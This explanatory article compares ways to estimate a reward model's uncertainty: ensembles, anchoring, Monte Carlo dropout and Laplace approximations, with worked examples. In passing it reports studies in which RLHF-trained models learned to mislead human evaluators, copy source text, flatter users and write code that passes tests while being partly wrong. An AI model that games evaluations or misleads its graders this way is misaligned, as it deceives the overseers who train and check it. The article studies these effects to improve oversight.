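# Comparing uncertainty methods for reward models against ground-truth labels

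## What is being compared, and what counts as the truth?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to grade every answer a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. In best-of-n sampling, a simpler use, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

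Both uses go wrong when the score is wrong, and the score alone doesn't show when that is likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that an ordinary reward model outputs confident judgements and unreliable guesses in the same form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that maximizing the expected reward is not enough when the reward's variance is large.

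Several techniques estimate the uncertainty of a reward model's score. Deep ensembles train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Shared-backbone ensembles do the same with less compute by adding several small parts to one common model. Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations, Bayesian last layers and epistemic neural networks produce a spread of plausible scores in other ways. The uncertainty is only useful if it is large where the score is wrong. To check that, an experimenter needs something better than the labels the reward model learned from.

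### Learning a score from comparisons

Raters seldom hand out scores themselves. They see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To learn from these marks, developers usually take a pretrained language model (the backbone), which turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (the embedding), and add a small final part (the head) that turns the embedding into a score. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

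p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.818, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward has no natural zero. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.20. If the rater picks B, it is 1.70, and training corrects the scores by a larger amount. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods, uses this loss as the common base for the methods it tests.

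### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction near 50% can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) makes this distinction.

If raters are evenly split between two well-written wedding toasts, one funny and one solemn, a reward model trained on thousands of such comparisons should still predict 50%. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because another thousand comparisons would not change the prediction. A reward model trained on no legal data has epistemic uncertainty when it compares two answers to a question about Portuguese inheritance law. One answer may be plainly better, and lawyers might agree on which, but the model has no basis for choosing. A few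 hundred legal comparisons would help.

The total variance of the rater's choice Y (1 for A, 0 for B) is exactly the sum of an epistemic term and an aleatoric term. The epistemic term is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible values of the model's parameters θ. The aleatoric term is the average, across the same values, of the variance that remains once θ is fixed. If all members of an ensemble predict 0.5 for the toasts, the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If half the members predict 0.9 on the legal question and half predict 0.1, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. The averaged probability is the same in both cases, so a separate epistemic term is needed to distinguish them.

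Authors differ on where to draw the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness lies in the rater's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Other work allows the reward to be noisy too. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of several human ratings of the same action.

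### Errors that the raters share

The usual way to test a reward model is to hold out some of the raters' comparisons and count how many it predicts correctly. This works well when the raters' errors are random, but it fails when the raters share a bias, because the held-out labels have the same bias.

Gleave and Irving recall an early case in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and trained a system that learned to copy the article's opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues blamed labellers under time pressure, who took copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If the same people had labelled more summaries, they would have rated the copying as good work too.

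In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave student programmers up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They compared the verdicts with the results of unit tests (small automatic checks that run the program on known inputs), using an average of 34 per problem. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with the test results. A crude rule, which approved any program that passed the two easiest tests, correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59. If those verdicts were treated as the truth, the crude rule would therefore score higher than the full set of tests.

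Uncertainty methods do not solve this problem. Suppose that raters pick the better of two answers only 30% of the time when the worse one sounds more assured. A reward model's estimate of that 30% becomes much more precise as the number of such comparisons grows from a hundred to a million. Its epistemic uncertainty shrinks, as it should, but the model still prefers the wrong answer, and new labels from the same raters will also favour the better answer only 30% of the time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same statistical point about stress. They argue that if working conditions bias judgements in one direction for long enough, averaging does not remove the bias, even when raters work independently. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but do not show that stress has this effect.

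There is firmer evidence for other habits that annotators share. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers studies in which annotators tended to choose longer responses and rewarded sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces mathematically how a bias toward answers that agree with the user, over answers that correct the user, passes into the learned reward.

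### Four substitutes for the truth

Experimenters have used four kinds of reference that go beyond an ordinary rater's labels. None is the truth in every respect, and an uncertainty method can score well against one and poorly against another.

**Expert and curated labels.** In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their labels with crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. Better labels matter more as reward models improve. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so a test against such raters partly measures the raters' mistakes.

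Expert labels are a weaker ground truth when experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to clinical philosophies that each psychiatrist applied coherently, so an average of the ratings may represent a view that none of them holds. Curated test sets can also depend on a model's judgement. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used kind of test for reward models, used the language model GPT-4o to sort responses into accurate and inaccurate for its factuality section. A reward model that made the same mistakes as GPT-4o would have them marked as correct.

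**Checkable answers.** Some tasks come with an answer key or a set of tests, so responses can be graded without being affected by how persuasive they are. Wen and colleagues used such tasks to measure how often human evaluators accepted wrong answers. On reading questions, evaluators accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards when the reward model had been trained on judgements on that same task, though the model's accuracy hardly changed. However, a check can miss errors it doesn't cover. After training against the two easiest tests, the programming model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

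In a video game or a simulated robot, a programmer has written the reward as a formula, so the true reward is known exactly for every situation, including strange ones no rater has seen. But a good result there may not carry over to language. Gleave and Irving report that Christiano and colleagues, in 2017, used ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label and needed fewer labels to learn about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks they tried. A similar ensemble gave Gleave and Irving no benefit on text summaries.

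A **gold reward model** is a stronger reward model that takes the place of the human labeller. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The design is still used with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

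A gold reward model supplies unlimited cheap labels and a true score for any response that optimization finds, however odd. But Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a proxy and its gold model may make the same mistakes, which the experiment would not count as errors. They also note that the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

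The way preference labels are generated determines how much aleatoric noise they contain. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, which removes this noise. Gleave and Irving instead drew each label at random from their reference model's predicted probabilities, so the noise remained and its size was known exactly.

### Measuring whether uncertainty matches error

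The model's error on each pair, relative to the reference, is either a right-or-wrong score or the distance between its predicted probability and the true one. Three measures recur in the experiments.

*Rank correlation* (usually Spearman's) measures how closely the ranking of pairs by uncertainty matches their ranking by error. It is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, 0 when they have no consistent relation, and −1 when one reverses the other.

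*The area under the ROC curve*, or ROC area, requires only a label of right or wrong for each pair. The curve plots the share of wrong pairs flagged against the share of right pairs flagged as the uncertainty threshold for flagging falls. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the area as the ability to rank incorrect outputs as more uncertain than correct ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pair has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

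*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, warns that pooling different kinds of data can inflate this figure. If a reward model has high uncertainty on all mathematics, where it often errs, and low uncertainty on all small talk, where it seldom errs, the pooled area will look good even if the uncertainty doesn't help predict errors within either subject.

*Expected calibration error* is computed from the predicted probabilities, not the epistemic term. It groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If the mean predicted probability in a bin of pairs is 90% and the model is right on 80% of them, that bin's gap is 0.10.

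A low calibration error does not prove that the uncertainty works. For example, a small ensemble might give its favoured response an average probability of 0.80 on ten pairs. The epistemic uncertainty is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

| Pair | Stated probability | Epistemic uncertainty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | right |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | right |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.03 | **wrong** |
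| 4 | 0.80 | 0.04 | right |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | right |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.06 | right |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.07 | right |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.08 | **wrong** |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.09 | right |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | right |

The ensemble's confidence is 80% and it is right on eight of the ten pairs, so its calibration error is zero. But its average uncertainty is 0.055 for both the wrong and the right pairs. The wrong pair has the higher uncertainty in 8 of the 16 ways to match a wrong pair with a right one, so the ROC area is 0.5. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is 0. A developer who sent the five most uncertain pairs to an expert would catch one of the two mistakes, the same as the average for five pairs drawn at random.

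If the two mistakes are in pairs 9 and 10 instead, the ROC area rises to 1. The calibration error stays at zero because its calculation doesn't use the third column. The rank correlation rises only to about 0.70 because each outcome is either right or wrong, which leaves many ties. A correlation of 0.70 therefore indicates a very different level of performance from a ROC area of 0.70.

Real ensembles can show a pattern similar to the one in the table. In Gleave and Irving's 2022 experiments, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, but the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error never exceeded 0.36. Pan and colleagues describe a related problem with methods whose intervals are guaranteed to contain the true reward, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee is an average over inputs, so a method can meet it with intervals that always contain the true reward on the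 easy 80% of inputs but do so only half the time on the hard 20%.

### Direct and indirect tests

All three measures are used in direct tests, which compare a model's predictions or uncertainties with a reference. An indirect test uses the uncertainty in a further task and measures the result. For example, it can measure whether a reward model learns faster when it uses its uncertainty to choose which comparisons to have labelled, or whether a language model ends up better when training penalizes uncertain rewards. *RewardUQ* notes that most earlier studies adopted a single method and judged it by such downstream results.

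Indirect tests are closer to what a developer cares about, but they are hard to interpret. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. The uncertainty estimates might have been poor, the rule for turning them into choices might have been poor, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving needed a direct test, with labels from a reference model, to conclude that poor uncertainty estimates were largely the cause.

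A successful result is also ambiguous. An ensemble's average score may be more accurate than a single model's, and a penalty on uncertain answers may help only by limiting how strongly the language model is optimized. To show that the uncertainty estimates themselves helped, an experimenter needs a control run that keeps the averaged score and drops the penalty, and ideally another that applies an equally strong penalty unrelated to disagreement within the ensemble.

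## How do ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure uncertainty?

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout give each response several scores instead of one and use the spread of those scores as the uncertainty. Suppose that K versions of a reward model score response y to prompt x as r_1(x, y) up to r_K(x, y). The reward is their mean and the uncertainty u is their standard deviation:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ r_k(x, y)

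u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

If five versions give scores of 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, the reward is their mean, 1.1, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, 0.27. *RewardUQ* uses these formulas. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides by K, the number of versions, instead of K − 1, which gives 0.24. For a fixed K, this scales every uncertainty by the same factor, so it does not change which responses look most uncertain.

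The intuition is that separately trained networks converge to similar predictions where they have seen data and differ elsewhere (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018, *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*). How far this holds for a reward model depends on what its versions share and what makes them differ.

### From full models to small adapters

The simplest ensemble consists of complete reward models. For each member, a developer adds a head with random starting weights to the same pretrained backbone and trains both on the comparisons, using a new random seed each time. If the backbone has M parameters and a head has L, an ensemble of k members has k(M + L) parameters (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*). Five members built on a 7-billion-parameter model therefore have about 35 billion.

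A shared-backbone ensemble avoids most of that compute and memory use. The frozen backbone computes each embedding once, and k small heads score it. Only the heads are trained, and the ensemble has M + kL parameters in total. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. However, all the heads depend on the same embedding. If the backbone gives almost the same embedding to a correct proof and a subtly wrong one, every head will score the two proofs almost alike, and the small spread will not reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues tried training the backbone together with the heads. This adapts the embedding to the task, but they warn that sharing one embedding may considerably limit diversity.

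LoRA adapters let each member change the backbone slightly. A layer of the backbone multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Member k keeps W frozen and multiplies by W + B_k A_k instead, where B_k is tall and narrow and A_k is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (A_k has 16 rows and B_k has 16 columns) holds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Each member therefore computes its own embedding and passes it to its own head. The total is M + kL + kA parameters, where A is the number of parameters in one member's adapter.

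Adapter training conventionally starts with random numbers in A_k and zeros in B_k. Their product is zero, so all the members start from the same backbone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adapters alone did not perform well because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the backbone and heads on one preference dataset, then the adapters and heads on a second. This solved the problem, but the members share whatever the backbone learned in the first stage, including its mistakes.

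### What makes the members differ

Ensemble members can differ from the start of pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, but neither kind removed the errors that all members made. Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model several times, so most ensembles get their variation from the fine-tuning seed, which typically sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training pairs.

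For linear heads on a frozen backbone, the fine-tuning seed produces no lasting difference at all. A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight and adds up the results, so r = w · z. For a training pair with embeddings z⁺ (preferred) and z⁻ (rejected), the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between them. With the usual penalty on large weights, the training loss is

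average of log(1 + e^(−w · (z⁺ − z⁻))) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is convex in w, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The second term is strictly convex, so the sum has exactly one lowest point, which training reaches from any start if it runs to completion. Twenty heads trained with different seeds therefore end up with the same weights, and u is zero for every response, including responses unlike anything in the training data. Any remaining spread comes only from stopping training early.

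Training the backbone alongside the heads does not avoid this, because the convex problem is still the same for every head, whatever backbone training produces. For heads with hidden layers, like those in *RewardUQ*, the loss can have many minima, so different seeds can lead to different heads. But these differences are not guaranteed to be largest where data are scarce.

Bootstrapping gives each member a different dataset. For each member, the developer draws n comparisons at random with replacement from the original n, so the member's dataset repeats some comparisons and omits about 37% of them. Each head's loss therefore has a different minimum. Resampling hardly changes a score that depends on thousands of comparisons, but if a score depends on only three, some members' datasets will omit most of them, and the score will vary between members.

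However, bootstrapping creates no uncertainty beyond what the observed data contain, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one number in the embedding is non-zero only when a response cites a court case, and no training response cites one. Then no bootstrap sample contains such a response either, so the penalty on large weights sets the corresponding weight to zero in every head. All the heads agree that citing a case has no effect on quality, even though the training data contain no evidence about it.

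Anchoring, proposed in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018), fixes this with a small change to the usual penalty, which now pulls each member's parameters towards their own random starting values instead of towards zero. For a linear head, λ‖w‖² becomes λ‖w_k − w_k,start‖². Each head's loss still has a single lowest point, but that point now differs from head to head. The comparisons don't affect the weight on the court-case feature, so each head keeps its random starting weight there. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a new response has a value of 2 on that feature, the feature alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.0. Where there are many comparisons, they outweigh the anchors and the heads come to agree.

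How much the heads disagree also depends on how the penalty scales with the data. In Pearce and colleagues' version, the penalty's weight is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, so the disagreement fades as N grows. *RewardUQ* divides the penalty by the number of parameters in a head, not by the number of comparisons. With a fixed λ, the disagreement would therefore level off above zero, and a developer who collects more comparisons would need to lower λ.

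Anchoring alone also tends to give too little spread. For example, if a weight's random starting values have a variance of 1 and the data alone would give an estimate with a variance of 1, Bayes' rule combines the two to give a variance of 0.5. Each anchored member ends up halfway between its anchor and the estimate from the data. All the members use the same data, so only the anchors vary, and the variance across members is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. Pearce and colleagues prove that when all the distributions are bell-shaped, anchoring alone underestimates the spread except in special cases. One exception is a weight that the data do not constrain at all, such as the one for court cases, where anchoring gives exactly the right spread.

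The missing variance comes from the data. If each member in the example also trains on targets with fresh random noise, the noise contributes another 0.25, which brings the total to the correct 0.5. Osband and colleagues prove that combining anchoring with this added noise reproduces the Bayesian answer exactly for linear models with Gaussian noise. Preference labels are choices rather than noisy numbers, so bootstrapping has to replace the added noise, and the result is only approximate. This is still a good reason to use anchoring and bootstrapping together.

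Osband and colleagues found that another form of anchoring worked better in reinforcement learning. They added a fixed random network to each ensemble member and trained the rest of the member so that the sum of their outputs fitted the data. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes the same progression from random starts to resampled data to fixed random networks.

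Training can also penalize similarity between ensemble members directly. Zhai and colleagues found that LoRA members with different random starts gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the members were too alike because each one learns only a small update to the same model. They therefore stacked all the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and rewarded a high ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm during training. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its extent in each independent direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dividing by it prevents training from raising the ratio just by scaling up the matrix.

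For example, suppose there are two members and each A matrix has a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the stacked matrix has singular values √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the ratio rises to √2, about 1.41.

This term separates the members' weights, but not necessarily their scores. Two members with very different A matrices will still give nearly the same score if their B matrices are close to zero and their heads match. Zhai and colleagues also train the ensemble with a loss that compares the members' average score for the preferred response with their average score for the rejected one, so the comparisons constrain only the average. If one member's score rises and another's falls by the same amount, the fit to the data does not change, and more data need not bring the two together. *RewardUQ* instead fits each member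 to the comparisons separately.

The nuclear-norm term has small reported benefits for prediction. With an ensemble of five members on Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% and lowered the calibration error from 0.496 to 0.485. On a much smaller model, accuracy stayed at 69.7% and calibration was slightly worse. Both measures test the average prediction, so they are weak evidence about whether the spread of the members' predictions improved.

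### Scores without a common zero

A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to all of a member's scores doesn't change its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this amount can vary by prompt: if r(x, y) fits the comparisons, r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well. The shift doesn't affect how a single reward model ranks responses to one prompt. But each member of an ensemble may learn a different constant, and the standard deviation of their scores then includes the differences between the constants as uncertainty.

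The table shows the five scores from the beginning for response A, along with scores for a second response, B. It then adds a constant to each member's scores.

| Member | A | B | Constant | A after | B after | A − B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
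| 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.32 | | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Every member still prefers A to B by the same margin, but the uncertainty of A has risen from 0.27 to 0.96. A training method that subtracts a multiple of u from the reward would now penalize A three and a half times as heavily, even though the evidence has not changed. Methods that use the lowest score in the ensemble have the same problem, because the lowest score for A falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and now comes from member 1 instead of member 5. If the constants vary between prompts, they also distort the ranking of prompts by uncertainty.

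One solution is to measure the spread of the margin, A − B, which is 0.21 with or without the constants. This works when the task is to compare two responses, for example when choosing which pairs to label. Reinforcement learning usually needs an uncertainty for a single response, so the constants have to be brought into line during training. Eisenstein and colleagues do this with a centring penalty. In the form that *RewardUQ* uses, each member's loss gains the term

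(γ/n) × Σ (r_k(x, y⁺) + r_k(x, y⁻))²

where the sum runs over the n training pairs. The penalty is zero when the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite. Member 1 prefers A by 0.5, so its ideal scores are 0.25 and −0.25, whatever constant it had before. If the penalty could act fully on this one pair, the five scores for A would become 0.25, 0.20, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The margins would not shrink.

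The weight γ has to be small. A large γ would push the average score of two answers to the same prompt towards zero, whether both were excellent or both terrible, even if the model had learned from other comparisons to tell excellent answers from terrible ones.

Anchoring can make the centring penalty more necessary. Any feature that depends only on the prompt is the same in z⁺ and z⁻, so it cancels out of the loss. Each anchored head therefore keeps its random starting weight on that feature, which gives every head a different C(x). In practice, the benefit of either term varies. *RewardUQ* tuned its 20-head ensemble on each of ten base models, and the best settings it found had no anchoring for two of them and no centring for three.

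### One model with random parts switched off

Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The developer runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a new random mask that determines which units are off. This produces many scores from one trained model, and the developer takes their mean and standard deviation.

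Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to approximating a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. For numerical predictions, they calculate the total variance as the variance across dropout masks, which represents epistemic uncertainty, plus a constant for noise in the data.

A linear head makes it easier to see what that variance measures. Let c_i be the contribution of unit i to the score, that is, its weight times its value. If dropout removes each unit with probability p and scales up the rest to keep the average score unchanged, the variance of the score is

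p / (1 − p) × Σ c_i²

Suppose two responses both score 2.0 and the dropout rate p is 0.1. In the first, a single unit contributes the whole 2.0, and the standard deviation across masks is 0.67. In the second, a hundred units contribute 0.02 each, and the standard deviation is 0.07. Dropout's variance therefore measures how much the score depends on a few units. This may be related to how well the training data support the score, but the variance formula doesn't include the number of similar training examples.

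Reward models have mostly used dropout in an unusual setting: a policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The trained policy π nevertheless implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model before DPO, and β is a constant the developer sets. The reward is high when DPO has made a response much more probable. The Z(x) term is another additive constant. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between responses to the same prompt.

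*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) added a dropout layer near the end of such a policy and trained the policy with dropout switched on. Each dropout mask gives the response a different probability and therefore a different reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −40. If five masks give it −35, −36, −34, −35.5 and −34.5, the rewards without the Z term are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

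The spread can be calculated for each token (a word or part of a word) or for the whole response. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* takes the mean and standard deviation of each token's log-probability. *RewardUQ* computes the reward of the whole response under each of 20 masks and then takes the standard deviation, so a rise on one token can offset a fall on another. In both cases, Gal and Ghahramani's theory applies only loosely, because it assumes dropout before every layer and these policies have one dropout layer near the output. The masks do not vary anything earlier in the network, so the spread does not capture uncertainty from those layers. Heads on a frozen backbone have the same limitation.

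### Does dropout's uncertainty shrink with more data?

The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that the variation in scores depends largely on the dropout rate p, which the developer chooses, rather than on the data. In the formula for the linear head, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 3.3 if the weights stay the same. *RewardUQ* included both values in its search for the best dropout rate.

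Osband and colleagues show that the spread across dropout masks need not shrink as a model sees more data. If a model trains with a fixed dropout rate on a hundred copies of a dataset instead of one, the average loss for any choice of weights stays the same, so the best weights and the spread across masks do too. A Bayesian who made the same observations a hundred times would be much more certain. In a simple case where d units estimate the average of some quantity, the standard deviation across masks is a fixed fraction of the estimate. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, that fraction is 3.3%, whether the model has seen ten observations or ten million.

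Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate causes this problem, but argue that the rate should not be fixed. In the Bayesian derivation, the rate is fitted to the data and should fall towards zero as the data grow. Earlier work chose the rate that performed best on validation data. Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate during training, with a loss that weights the term favouring high rates by 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Training on a hundred copies of the data would therefore change the result, and the proof by Osband and colleagues doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed rate and a fixed penalty.

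They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. As the number of points rose from 10 to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell, and the learned dropout rates went from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. So dropout's uncertainty can shrink with more data. But Osband and colleagues respond that there is no guarantee of how fast it shrinks, and the experiment shows only that it falls.

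*RewardUQ* used validation data to choose among dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so the chosen rate is specific to that dataset and its size. A developer who collects comparisons in rounds would have to choose the rate again after each round or learn it during training. Otherwise, the model's uncertainty estimates could stay high for kinds of response on which it already has ample data.

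## How do Laplace approximations, Bayesian last layers and epistemic neural networks measure uncertainty?

Bayesian methods account for how many relevant comparisons support a score, which the formulas for ensembles and dropout don't include. A developer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the comparisons to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each set is afterwards. The uncertainty of a score is its spread across the posterior.

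Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights. A Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, usually for only a small part of the network. If that part is the final layer, the result is a Bayesian last layer. An epistemic neural network is instead a single network trained to output many plausible reward functions.

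### The Laplace approximation for a linear head

Take a linear head on a frozen backbone, so that r = w · z, where z is the embedding. Assume that before training, each weight in w has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. For each comparison, let d = z⁺ − z⁻ be the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response. Bayes' rule then gives, up to a constant,

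−log posterior(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−w · d)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry loss with the usual penalty on large weights. Ordinary training therefore finds the most plausible weights, ŵ, and a developer can add the uncertainty afterwards. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for a language reward model whose head has about 512 parameters. If the training loss averages over n comparisons instead of summing them, the λ in the formulas below is n times the λ used in training.

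The loss is lowest at ŵ, and close to ŵ it rises approximately as ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. A loss of this shape corresponds to a Gaussian posterior with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. In a steep direction, even a small change in the weights would fit the comparisons much worse, so few values remain plausible. In a flat direction, many do. For the linear head, *RewardUQ* gives

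H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + λI

u(x, y) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the preferred response. The outer product d dᵀ is a matrix with d_i × d_j in row i and column j, so each comparison adds curvature only in the direction in which its two responses differ. The term λI comes from the prior and keeps the uncertainty finite in directions that no comparison covers.

The factor p(1 − p) is the comparison's weight in the sum. It is 0.25 when the model predicts 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome provides little information about w because many values of w fit it about equally well. For instance, raising the margin from 4.6 to 5.0 changes the predicted probability only from 99.0% to 99.3%.

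These comparison weights depend on ŵ, which changes every time the developer retrains the model, so someone who collects labels in rounds would have to recompute the whole sum after each round. Das and colleagues, whose version *RewardUQ* follows, avoid this by setting every comparison weight to 1, so that a new comparison only adds one outer product to H. Because the correct weight never exceeds 0.25, the simplified H overstates the evidence at least fourfold, and where the data outweigh the prior, u comes out at half its proper size or less. Multiplying every u by a constant would not correct this, because the overstatement is greater for comparisons that the model predicts more confidently. A hundred comparisons predicted at 99% contribute about as much to the weighted H as four predicted at 50%, but they contribute 25 times as much to the unweighted H.

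Without the weights, H doesn't depend on the labels at all, so u is the same whether the raters all agreed on a hundred comparisons or split evenly. It measures how well the data cover a direction, which is what epistemic uncertainty should reflect, and a developer can calculate how much a comparison would reduce it before anyone labels the comparison. But unexpected labels can't raise u, even if they clearly show that the true reward isn't linear in the embedding.

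### A worked example

Suppose the embedding has two features, λ is 1 and every comparison has a weight of 1. In 100 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 on feature 1 and match on feature 2. In one comparison, they differ by 1 on feature 2 and match on feature 1. H then has 100 + 1 = 101 and 1 + 1 = 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

u(1, 0) = √(1/101) = 0.10

u(0, 1) = √(1/2) = 0.71

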